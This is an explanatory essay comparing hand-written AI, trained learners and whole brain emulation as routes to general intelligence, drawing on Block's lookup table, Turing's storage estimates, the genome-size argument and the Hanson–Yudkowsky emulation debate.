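# Writing Intelligence Directly Instead of Simulating the Brain: The Argument and the Record of AGI Projects

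## What it would mean to write intelligence directly

A brain takes in signals from the eyes, ears and skin and turns them into speech and movement. Since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to make computers do the same, but have disagreed about how. Some think people can work out how thinking operates and write it down as a program, perhaps a fairly short one. Others think nobody understands thinking well enough for that, and that a surer approach is to scan a brain, simulate its cells on a computer, and then either run the simulation or search it for a shorter program that does the same job.

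Both camps are after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can work across most domains in which people can. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates, sorts AGI projects by what they try to reproduce: the brain's structure, human behaviour, the ability to solve hard practical problems, the mind's functions (memory, reasoning, perception and so on), or some general principle of rational action. He says the best way to reach one of these goals is usually a poor way to reach the others. Someone who wants only the problem-solving ability will therefore see simulating a brain as a very indirect way to get it.

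Today's leading systems, large language models, don't fit neatly into either camp. People write a fairly short training program, which sets billions of numbers by fitting them to text.

### Behaviour and the program behind it

A system's input-output behaviour is the output it gives for each input, regardless of what happens inside it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block writes it as a list of conditionals: if input *i*₁ arrives, the system emits output *o*₁; if *i*₂ arrives, it emits *o*₂; and so on. Two programs have the same behaviour when they give the same output for every possible input, including inputs that nobody ever tries.

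Very different programs can pass that test. To add two numbers of up to five digits, one program could use the school method, adding the digits from right to left and carrying the one. Another could look up the answer in a stored table of every pair of numbers and its sum, which would have 10¹⁰ rows. A user at the keyboard could not tell the two programs apart. To add twenty numbers of up to ten digits each, the school method barely changes, but the table needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ rows. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) gives a principle that covers both cases, which is that a program with enough memory can cut its computing to a minimum.

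### Four routes to an intelligent program

The most direct route is hand-written AI, in which people write the program themselves, setting down the knowledge or the rules of reasoning. Block describes a small example, ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist of the 1960s. Its code, about two hundred lines long, looked for key words such as "father", ranked them, and answered with a stock phrase like "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It fooled people for a few minutes at a time, but it could do only what Weizenbaum had written into it.

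People can instead write a learner and train it. The learner starts with little or no knowledge of its subject and adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit a body of examples. The people who write it don't need to know what it will learn. Block expected any truly intelligent machine to become intelligent through built-in mechanisms for learning and problem solving. He was willing to call that intelligence the machine's own, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child and not the parents.

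Whole brain emulation requires a good theory of nerve cells but no theory of reasoning. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the idea as scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up a roadmap for this, but the field remains small, with fewer than 500 people in the world working on it, according to the web page for the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

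The remaining route starts from a working emulation. Researchers could replace its parts with simpler ones, check that the behaviour stays the same, and repeat this until they had a much shorter program. Block imagines a machine close to this end product, which computes your replies from a theory of your psychology, whereas an emulation would use the states of your neurons. He puts such a theory in "the distant future".

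### Three things that "short" can mean

People who think intelligence is simple often say that its program could be short. "Short" can describe the code that people must write, the finished program with all the data it needs, or the steps and working memory needed to run it. One of these can shrink while another grows.

In hand-written AI, the code people write is nearly the same as the finished program, whereas a language model's short training code produces billions of learned numbers. The addition table is an extreme case. A few lines of code can fill its ten billion rows by calling an ordinary adding routine on every pair of numbers, yet each answer takes only a single lookup.

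An emulation would probably need only modest code, because the same equations apply to a great many cells, but it would need a great deal of data. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) estimates that the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses (the junctions between neurons). Storing one byte per synapse would take 100 terabytes, not counting the record of which neurons each synapse joins, and running the emulation would mean updating all of these data many times a second.

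There is a standard measure for the size of the finished program. The description length of a result, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the size of the shortest program that produces it:

*K*(*x*) = min { |*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

Here *x* is the result, *p* is a program, |*p*| is its length in bits, and *U* is the chosen programming language. Choosing a different language changes *K* by at most a fixed amount, the size of a translator between the two.

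A million digits of pi look much like a million rolls of a ten-sided die, but a program of a few hundred characters can print the digits of pi. It can use an old formula, π = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239), in which each arctangent is a simple sum that a computer can calculate to any precision. The die rolls have no such formula. Each roll carries log₂10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so the million carry about 3.32 million bits, or 415 kilobytes. A program that prints them almost certainly has to contain them, so it can't be much smaller than that. This is because there are fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than *n* bits, and each prints at most one sequence, so programs that save more than 100 bits can print fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the possible sequences.

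The description length of a behaviour is the size of the shortest program that gives the right output for every input. For adding twenty numbers, that program is tiny, however large a table of all the answers would be. Description length ignores running time. The short program for pi has to compute the digits, which takes longer than printing them from a stored copy.

An upper bound on description length is much easier to prove than a lower bound. Any program that produces a result shows that the shortest description is no longer than that program. But no general procedure can find the shortest program for an arbitrary result, and someone who had only the digits of pi and had never heard of circles might spend a lifetime without finding a short program that generates them. Aaronson relays a similar worry from the mathematician Gil Kalai, that an efficient program that converses like a person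 may well exist but finding it may still take an impossible amount of computation.

### One person, or people in general

Matching human competence means doing what people in general can do. It doesn't require copying a particular brain, which would mean reproducing one person's responses, including everything that person has learned. The Turing Test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, requires only competence. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, a reply to Block, doubts that programmers will ever simulate a particular woman well enough to fool her close friends, but points out that a program taking the test only has to sound as if it might be someone's aunt.

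An exact copy of a competent adult has human competence, so the shortest program with human competence cannot have a greater description length than the shortest copy of any such adult. It can be much shorter, because its designer can choose the smallest program that has that competence. A copy must also contain arbitrary facts about the person, such as the name of her first teacher, the layout of her kitchen and her wrong idea of how a certain film ends. No rule generates these facts, so each one makes the program longer.

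The psychologist Landauer (1986) estimated that an adult remembers around 10⁹ bits, or about 125 megabytes, based partly on measured rates at which people store things in long-term memory and forget them. The portion unique to one person is smaller, because some of what people remember, such as the vocabulary of their language, is shared. The estimate also leaves out temperament.

The gap narrows if "competence" means that of an educated adult on the first day, since the finished program must then contain some education. It is widest for a system that can pick up its education later. Wang and Ben Goertzel, another AGI researcher, had that kind of system in mind in 2007 when they wrote of "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". An emulation gets the personal facts from the scan even if nobody wants them. People who want only competence can leave those facts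 out, whether they write a program, write a learner, or derive a shorter program from an emulation.

### Block's lookup table

Block devised his best-known example to attack the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. He imagined a machine with that capacity and nothing else. A very large team of programmers lists every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one, and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on until the hour ends. The machine never says anything stupid, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because some programmer thought of every clever remark it makes.

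The list is finite, so the machine is logically possible, but the list would be too large to store. With only 100 words per exchange, each from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ possible exchanges. Aaronson cites a cosmological limit of roughly 10¹²² bits on any process that people could observe, so the table would not fit even if each entry took one bit.

McDermott notes that the table can be smaller if the search key leaves out the machine's replies, since the judge's messages already determine them. If the judge types half of the 100 words, that leaves 10²⁰⁰ rows. Most of those are gibberish, which one could try to exclude. Block counts only meaningful sentences and still gets 10¹⁵⁰⁰ for a full hour of conversation. McDermott lets the judge type anything within generous rules on spelling and punctuation, and gets about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages for a single turn.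 Fifty turns make 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ (he prints 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, but his factors multiply to the larger number).

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, asked how long a conversation the largest possible lookup table could cover. He assumed speech at 200 words a minute and, because English is so predictable, only 5 bits of information per word. If the table filled the observable universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres on a side), it would cover 37 seconds of conversation. A universe ten times older would add little more than half a second. Allowing for the time that signals need to cross the store lowers the limit to 27 seconds, and a machine a mile in radius with a more realistic storage density could cover less than six.

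Block anticipated this objection and was not much troubled by it. The definition he was attacking is a claim about what the word "intelligence" means, so a merely conceivable machine is enough for a counterexample. Savova and Peshkin, in *Is the Turing Test Good Enough?*, reject this kind of reasoning and call it "the fallacy of resource-unbounded intelligence". Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes the example itself. In his view, the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, so there is no need to look inside.

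McDermott's objection, the most interesting one here, concerns how one program turns into another. Suppose somebody had a working computational model of Aunt Bertha, one that thinks if she does. The model runs a loop that reads a message, updates what she believes, and replies. Programmers' tools routinely "unroll" loops, writing out the repeated steps in sequence to make the program faster but longer. Because only finitely many messages fit in an hour, one could in principle keep unrolling until only a gigantic set of "if the judge types this, answer that" instructions remained. That set is Block's table, and nobody had to think up the replies. McDermott asks which step removed the intelligence and sees no plausible candidate. The question is a good one, but many small changes can add up to a large one, just as removing sand grain by grain eventually leaves no heap.

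Block seems to be right that behaviour, even over every possible input, does not determine what goes on inside a machine. This matters less for judging real machines, because one that fits in a building and keeps up an open conversation for an hour cannot be looking up stored replies. It must produce them in some more compact way. Aaronson reports the argument that such compactness would require concepts, learning and reasoning inside the program, and finds it interesting without committing to it. The inference needs a long and searching test, since ELIZA managed with two hundred lines of code because people were not trying to catch it out.

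The table also limits what a sceptic can claim. Since some program, however absurd, would pass a Turing Test of any fixed length, Aaronson concludes that nobody can call the feat impossible for computers. The sceptic has to claim instead that every such program needs time, memory or program size that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. No one has compelling evidence for that, and the brain looks like a counterexample, unless it does something that an ordinary computer cannot do efficiently. An emulation would avoid the table's exponential growth because, as Block observes of machines that simulate a person, a longer conversation only means solving the same equations more times.

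Expanding a compact mind into a lookup table is mechanical. Finding a compact program requires a search with no general method, whether one starts from that table, from a brain emulation with its 10¹⁴ synapses, or only from examples of how people behave.

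## How short could the program be? Turing's estimate and the genome argument

Nobody has a general method for finding the shortest program with human competence, but people have been guessing its length since 1950. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced his test, Turing (1950) predicted that within about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes of questions. He then asked how large a program this would take.

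### Sixty workers for fifty years

Turing said he would be surprised if the machine needed more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage (125 megabytes), "at any rate against a blind man". A machine competing with a blind man would not have to know what things look like. Turing cited estimates of the brain's capacity from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ digits. He favoured the low end, and suspected that most of the capacity was used for visual impressions and very little for the higher kinds of thinking. He put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ digits, twice his upper estimate for the machine.

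Turing's estimate was an informed guess. Landauer later estimated that an adult's memories also amount to about 10⁹ bits, though Turing's total had to cover reasoning as well.

Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he concluded that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". At that rate a billion digits would take a million working days, so each of the sixty would have to work 333 days a year. At 250 days a year, the job would take 4,000 worker-years, or eighty people for fifty years. By comparison, Fred Brooks, who managed IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, thought that perhaps 5,000 worker-years had gone into it. But IBM's programmers knew what an operating system was supposed to do, while Turing's would have had to know how a mind works before they could write the program.

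Turing wanted a quicker method, and proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that programmers could easily write the mechanism. He expected that educating the program would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

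Turing did not expect anyone to get the child machine right the first time. The experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this with evolution: the machine's structure corresponds to the hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected this process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it, whereas evolution depends on random mutations.

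Turing also saw a limit on teaching by reward and punishment. A pupil taught only this way receives at most one binary digit per signal, so at one signal a second, day and night, 10⁹ digits would take almost 32 years. The teacher therefore needs another channel, such as a symbolic language for giving orders. Turing left open whether the child machine should be as simple as possible or start with a complete system of logical inference, and he never said how long its program would be. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

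### The genome as an upper limit

Human DNA offers a way to put a number on it. A fertilised egg grows into a baby, and the baby, given an ordinary upbringing, grows into an intelligent adult. Whatever the baby inherits must therefore be enough to start the process. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil turned this into a calculation. P. Z. Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, quotes a press account of it in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, a post he wrote in 2010 to attack it. It goes like this:

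1. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits, so the genome holds 6 billion bits. That is 750 million bytes, which Kurzweil rounds up to 800 million.
2. Much of the genome is redundant. Compressing it leaves about 50 million bytes.
3. About half of that is for the brain, which makes 25 million bytes.
4. That is equivalent to a million lines of code, at 25 bytes a line.

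According to the same account, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough. Kurzweil's figures have changed. In *One Half an Argument*, an earlier reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published by Edge, he put the whole genome at 23 million bytes after removing repeats such as Alu, which occurs hundreds of thousands of times.

Kurzweil's compression step looks wrong as he describes it. Repeats make up around half of human DNA, but the copies have drifted apart over time, so no lossless method shrinks the genome fifteenfold. Fifty million bytes is easier to defend as a guess at how much of the genome is functional, which geneticists often put at a tenth or less. Assigning half of that to the brain is also a guess. But the argument doesn't depend on either step. The uncompressed 750 million bytes would still be an upper limit, and it is more than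 100,000 times smaller than the 100 terabytes needed to store one byte for every synapse. If Kurzweil's 25 million bytes were right, Turing's sixty workers could type them out in ten years.

The physicist Michael Nielsen reached a similar number another way in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at roughly 125 million base pairs, which is 250 million bits. Nielsen assumes, for the sake of argument, that half of these concern the brain, leaving 125 million bits, or about 16 million bytes. English text carries about one bit per letter, so that equals 25 million words, or some thirty copies of the King James Bible. He thinks no single person could understand that much, but a group of specialists could. He doesn't expect anyone to get the program down to a thousand lines.

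Nielsen's 125 million bits measure the difference between the human and chimpanzee genomes, so they would be enough only for someone who already had a chimpanzee program to modify. No such program exists, so the whole genome is the safer limit for a programmer starting from nothing. Nielsen admits that the key to intelligence might lie in what the two species share, but he guesses that the most interesting principles are in the 125 million bits. The neuroscientist Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, sees no evidence that the human brain uses any basic principle that a mouse's brain lacks. Because modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, he suspects that language and reasoning were fairly easy to add once the rest was in place. If he is right, a programmer who wrote only the human additions would miss the hard part.

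### "The genome is not the program"

Myers objected to the premise that the design of the brain is in the genome. He saw the genome as a set of molecular tools, with some conditional logic that makes cells respond to their surroundings. The brain takes shape as billions of cells signal to one another, and biologists understand only a small part of this process. He wrote that "the genome is not the program; it's the data", and that the program is the organism's development.

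One of Myers's examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that is active in the brain. He says it comes to about 12 bytes by Kurzweil's reckoning. But RHEB helps regulate how cells multiply, through its effects on several other proteins, and biologists had to discover this by experiment because nobody could have worked it out from the sequence.

Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from its DNA. He had cited the genome in answer to people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code, as one of several reasons for thinking the design simpler than that. He said researchers would learn the design by studying brains.

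Myers was not satisfied, and argued in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010) that the information in a seed doesn't limit the complexity of the process it starts, because later events add more. You can't learn how much information is in the operating systems and games that run on an Intel processor by counting its transistors, and a perfect copy of the processor doesn't include the games.

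The neurologist Steven Novella mostly sided with Myers in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). Kurzweil had said that the genome limits the information in the brain before it interacts with its environment. Novella answered that no brain exists without that interaction. The visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself, the motor system needs to work against gravity, and the language areas need to hear language. He also rejected Kurzweil's point that the cortex repeats one module about a billion times, because each copy has its own meaningful pattern of connections to the rest of the brain and the body.

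### What the limit covers

One can accept all of this biology and still get a limit. Suppose somebody wrote a program *D* that simulates the development of a fertilised egg, including the chemistry of its cells and whatever the egg contains at the start. They would run it on the genome *G* and a description *W* of what reaches the embryo in the womb. The output would be a working model of a newborn's brain, so apart from a small constant for joining the parts together,

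*K*(newborn) ≤ |*G*| + |*D*| + |*W*|

Myers is right that *D* and *W* belong in the sum. Nobody has written *D*, so its size is a matter of judgement, but it is probably modest. The basic laws of physics take up little space. Much the same cellular machinery reads the DNA of mice and of people, so it can't contain much that is special to human brains. Chemical events don't add information just by being numerous and complicated, in the same way that a long computation of pi doesn't lengthen the short program that produces it.

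Chance events do add information. *Lost in translation*, a paper on how brains differ between people, compares the genome's 6 × 10⁹ bits with a common estimate of 10¹⁴ bits for the brain before birth, and concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone. Most of the detail must then come from chance and surroundings. But healthy babies who differ in all that detail still grow up intelligent, so a program that only has to match human competence doesn't need any particular baby's detail and can use a random-number generator instead. Copying a particular brain would require that brain's own detail, and Myers was right that a uniform array of modules would never reproduce Kurzweil's brain.

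In the processor comparison, the design limits how complicated the processor is, but not the software that people later load onto it. In the same way, the genome limits how complicated the newborn is, which Turing compared to a notebook with its mechanism in place and its pages blank. The genome contains none of an adult's education, so a program that is competent on its first day needs the results of an education in addition to the 750 million bytes. Novella's examples add slightly to this requirement, because even basic abilities such as seeing need the right input, which somebody has to provide.

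The limit also applies only to length, not speed. A program that simulated every molecule in an embryo would be far too slow to use. The blog post *Complexity of Intelligence* (2010) tries to extend the limit to programs that don't need such a simulation. If one in every 2ⁿ programs in some language does a job, it takes about *n* bits to pick one out. The post questions whether intelligent programs should be more common in DNA than in a computer language. DNA has an obvious advantage at folding proteins, since the molecules do it physically, but according to the post it has no such obvious advantage at thinking. The post estimates that an ordinary program could match the brain's abilities, without simulating the brain, in 50 million bytes or less.

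That is a reasonable presumption, but it is far from the proof the post claims. Cells have a large advantage in that billions of them work at once, which makes a brain fast but doesn't shorten its description. A shorter program that is also fast enough to use may well exist, though the genome doesn't guarantee it.

### Evidence for compact wiring rules

If the genome argument is right, a small set of rules must be able to wire up a very large network that works. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) compares the capacity of the genome with the size of the wiring. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which neuron connects to which takes about 90,000 bits. Its genome can hold some 200 million, so it has room to list every connection. The human cortex has about 10¹⁰ neurons, and listing its connections would take at least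 10¹⁵ bits, which is 100,000 to a million times more than the genome can hold. The human genome must therefore contain rules for making connections rather than a list of them. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size.

An experiment on ferrets suggests that some of these rules are general. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, rerouted the nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets so that visual signals went to the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound. In an ordinary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to lines at similar angles and together form an orderly map of all the angles. A map of this kind developed in the ferrets' auditory cortex. In a companion study, the group trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to light and sound, then tested them with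 light that could reach only the auditory cortex. The ferrets responded to it as light, MIT News reported.

The map was less orderly than a normal one, and Nielsen points out that the behavioural tests checked only very crude vision. Still, the genome apparently doesn't need separate instructions for visual and auditory cortex, because one procedure that organises itself around its input can build much of both.

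A short program could still consist of many different procedures. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, held that the brain has hundreds of regions with different architectures and that intelligence comes from this diversity rather than from a single principle. Nielsen replies that the regions may all arise from common principles, just as gravity accounts for both comets and tides, but he admits that the evidence doesn't settle the question. The genome argument holds either way, because hundreds of special mechanisms would still have to fit into the same 750 million bytes, though a programmer might have to discover each of them separately.

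Zador thinks animals inherit much more than a learning rule. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Rat pups form a map of space in the brain the first time they explore outside the nest, although the contents of the map depend on where they are. Zador calls the compression of such abilities into a small genome the "genomic bottleneck". If he is right, the newborn brain contains more mechanism than Turing hoped.

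Shuvaev, Zador and two colleagues tested the idea with artificial neural networks. They used a large "p-network" to do a task and a much smaller "g-network" to represent the genome. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label, ten digits long in the simplest case. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair generates all the large network's connections. The researchers trained the large network briefly on the task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections, rebuilt the large one from the small one's output, and repeated this hundreds of times. Then they measured how well a newly generated large network did the task with no further training.

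| Task | Compression | Performance before further training |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct (98% for a fully trained network) |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct |
| Sorting colour photographs into ten classes | 92-fold | 76% correct (89% fully trained, 10% by chance) |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | 492-fold, then up to about 3,500-fold | Close to the trained level |
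| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained level |

At 322-fold compression, 1,973 numbers replaced 636,010. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections, performance on the digits fell to chance, so the small network had captured which neurons should connect and not just the typical strength of a connection. The compressed cheetah ran normally, whereas uncompressed training often produced one that tumbled or slid along on its back. The compressed version also adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half.

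These ratios partly reflect waste in the original networks. Shuvaev and colleagues note that engineers can often delete 90 per cent of a network's connections with little loss. The ratios also fall well short of the hundred-thousand-fold or greater compression that the cortex requires. The researchers expect the smallest workable g-network to grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, which would allow much higher ratios in larger networks, but they haven't shown this at close to the scale of a brain.

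A more serious limitation is that the small networks mostly stored skills and did not produce better learners. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random connections. On the photographs, the generated network started ahead but then improved at the same rate as any other. The best sign of something more general came in the move from photographs to pictures of house numbers. The compressed version, with 92 times fewer parameters, transferred as well as the full network, and its first two layers transferred better. But Turing's child machine has to be good at learning, and the experiments did little to show that a compact genome can produce a good learner.

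Other groups have tried different rules. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the small network specifies a range of likely connection strengths, and development draws from it at random. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) reviews a method in which every neuron expresses a few genes and a small table sets how the genes interact. With 1,000 neurons and 20 genes, that takes about 40,000 numbers instead of a million. The review also covers 2022 work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who used an evolutionary search to adjust only the chance that one type of cell connects to another. The resulting networks could control movement without any learning.

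Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, built a network from copies of one module. The tasks tested memory, such as reporting whether the last *n* digits of a stream contained an odd number of ones. Each harder task needed another module, which added 6,400 connections to train when modules had 80 neurons. When a tiny network generated these connections instead, it hardly had to grow as modules were added. Generating the connections this way also made networks with small modules more resistant to random damage, although it saved fewer parameters in those networks. These are toy problems, but like the genome, the method reuses one design many times and needs only a compact rule for joining the copies.

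### A short program can be very hard to find

These arguments about length don't show what the rules are. *Complexity of Intelligence* argues that 50 million bytes would be enough, but notes that there are 2⁴⁰⁰ ᵐⁱˡˡⁱᵒⁿ possible combinations of that many bytes.

Turing gave a small example of the difficulty. He had set up a program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they hadn't tried. The program was short and its whole behaviour was open to inspection, but that didn't make it possible to find, and modern ciphers rely on the same fact.

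Intelligence is presumably not scrambled on purpose, and evolution did find it. In a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI is transformative AI), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation that took. She added up the computation done by the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons appeared, roughly a billion years ago, and got about 10⁴¹ arithmetic operations. This is about 2¹³⁶, so evolution can have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible genomes. It succeeded because half-working brains were also useful, and it could improve them step by step. Researchers who build child machines one after another are also counting on being able to improve partly working versions.

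Cotra's total may be too low. It leaves out the world the animals lived in, which anyone rerunning evolution on a computer would also have to simulate. And people can make this estimate only on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, so evolution may have been very lucky to do it with that much computation.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach. He argued that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. This is a strong objection to treating 10⁴¹ operations as what engineers will need. Turing had already given a reason to expect a much smaller number, since an experimenter can see why a machine failed. The objection has less force against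 using the figure as a loose ceiling, which is nearer to what Cotra did. She gave it about a tenth of the weight in her forecast, alongside much lower estimates. But a ceiling that high is of little use to someone writing the program, who needs to know how much of evolution's search human insight can replace.

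## Which is easier, rewriting the brain's functions or emulating its cells?

Anyone who wants to use evolution's result without repeating its search can start from the human brain, either by emulating its cells or by working out what its parts achieve and writing new programs that achieve the same things. Writing new programs takes less computing than emulation but more thought.

### Grain size and Moravec's compiler

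In an essay for the website Edge, the roboticist Hans Moravec treated this as a choice of grain, the size of the smallest piece of the brain that a program imitates. A program could imitate single neurons, edge detectors (small circuits in the retina that signal where a light area meets a dark one), or whole abilities, such as recognising a face.

A program that imitates the brain in larger pieces needs less computing, since it can skip the inner workings of each piece. But it is harder to design, because far more programs could do the job of a large piece than of a small one, and the designer has to find an efficient one among them. Moravec thought the computers of his day might be able to run humanlike intelligence if somebody found a sufficiently abstract program, though finding it might take geniuses several lifetimes. He said nobody knew, and that even the best program might be too big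 for those computers and too hard for any human to devise.

Moravec also imagined avoiding the choice with an optimising compiler, a program that translates the code people write into machine instructions and makes it run faster without changing what it does. A powerful enough one could turn a neuron-level simulation of a brain into very efficient code that looked like a traditional AI program and had the same input-output behaviour as the simulation. But he thought such a compiler would need superhuman mental power, because it would be solving the problem of AI by itself.

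Ordinary compilers make small, safe changes, such as calculating a fixed value once instead of on every pass through a loop, or deleting code whose result is never used. On a brain simulation, these changes would save some arithmetic, but the program would still simulate all 10¹¹ neurons. To go further, the compiler would have to discover, for example, that a certain million cells recognise faces, and replace them with a method of recognising faces that doesn't simulate cells. Doing this for the whole brain would mean finding out what every part does and inventing a better way to do it, which is what AI researchers have been trying to do since the 1950s. Moravec allowed that the compiler might be brilliant at this task and useless at everything else.

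Engineers might get part of the way without such a compiler if they accepted approximate copies. The economist Robin Hanson suggested this in 2008, in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the future of AI on the blog Overcoming Bias (collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). Hanson expected the first working emulation to be slow and expensive. Its makers would try many shortcuts, checking each time that the emulated person stayed sane. He thought they would easily make it several orders of magnitude more efficient, but that further gains would then be hard to find.

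Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make a brain emulation so much more efficient without understanding its software well enough to write an AI from scratch. He accepted the idea of emulating a whole bird, but thought it a much stronger claim that people could make the emulated bird vastly more efficient without knowing how it works. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably contain far more detail than it needed.

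Both sides may be right, but about different simplifications. Leaving out chemistry that doesn't affect a cell's signals requires no theory of thinking. Turning a model of simplified cells into a short program probably does, and so far researchers have extracted readable code only from small networks.

### Hanson's case for copying cells

Hanson calls an emulated person an "em". He said on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that an em with artificial eyes, ears, hands and a mouth could talk and do a job.

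Hanson's first argument is that people can port software, meaning move it to a different kind of computer, without understanding it. He made this argument on the podcast EconTalk, according to the writer Timothy Lee. A company that replaces an old computer can keep using a payroll program whose programmers retired long ago if somebody writes an emulator, which makes the new machine carry out the old machine's instructions. Hanson claimed that people could likewise scan a brain's neurons and port them to silicon without knowing in any detail how the brain works.

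He developed a second argument in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, a post on Overcoming Bias. It has four steps:

1. To replace something, people have to understand it well enough to build a working substitute.
2. Ordinary AI, by which Hanson means every approach other than emulation, needs a substitute for nearly everything useful that a whole brain does. Emulation needs a substitute only for what brain cells do for the brain, which is to take in signals, change their internal state and send out signals.
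3. Emulation also needs brain scans and fast computers. But the simpler brain cells are, the less detail the scans have to capture and the smaller the computers can be.
4. The contest therefore depends mainly on whether brains or brain cells are easier to model.

Hanson expected emulating the brain's cells to be easier. The cells that handle the first stages of sight and hearing seem to do fairly simple jobs, as do most cells in other organs. But people do a very wide range of things, and a system that can do all of them may be complicated even if each task has a simple program.

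He accepted that a good model of a brain could be simpler than a good model of a brain cell. For that to be true, though, evolution's design for intelligence would have to be far more complicated than necessary, and the cells it happened to use would have to be impossible to simplify. He found this unlikely, because many variations on brains that used fewer resources had evolved, and none had kept the intelligence.

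The third step leaves out the connections between neurons. A simple cell model reduces the detail needed for each cell, but the scan still has to record which neurons connect and how strongly, for some 10¹⁴ synapses.

The first step has a bigger problem, because people who write a learning program don't have to understand what it learns. One reader told Hanson on Overcoming Bias that the success of machine learning showed that intelligence comes from data rather than code. This reader expected that training AI in increasingly complex simulated environments would produce general AI before anyone built an em. If so, people need to understand only the learning method, which might be simpler than a brain or even a single brain cell. Another reader, who had worked in a lab that simulated neural networks, recalled that a whole network of crude neurons was easier to model than one real neuron in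 detail.

### Artificial ears, proteins and the weather

Lee disputed the comparison with software, arguing that one computer can emulate another only because people designed both. A computer's specification defines which details matter, so an emulator can reproduce the mathematical design and ignore the physics of the chips. The brain has no such specification, so a modeller has to guess which details matter, and every guess will be slightly wrong. Lee expected these small errors to grow into large ones in a simulation of a whole brain, as they do in weather forecasts.

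Hanson quoted this objection in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, another Overcoming Bias post, and answered it with an argument about signal processors, which are systems designed to maintain a certain relation between their inputs and outputs. A signal processor always contains vastly more physical detail than its signals, down to the motion of every atom. If that detail leaked into the signals, the output would be useless, so a good signal processor must insulate its signals from almost everything else inside it.

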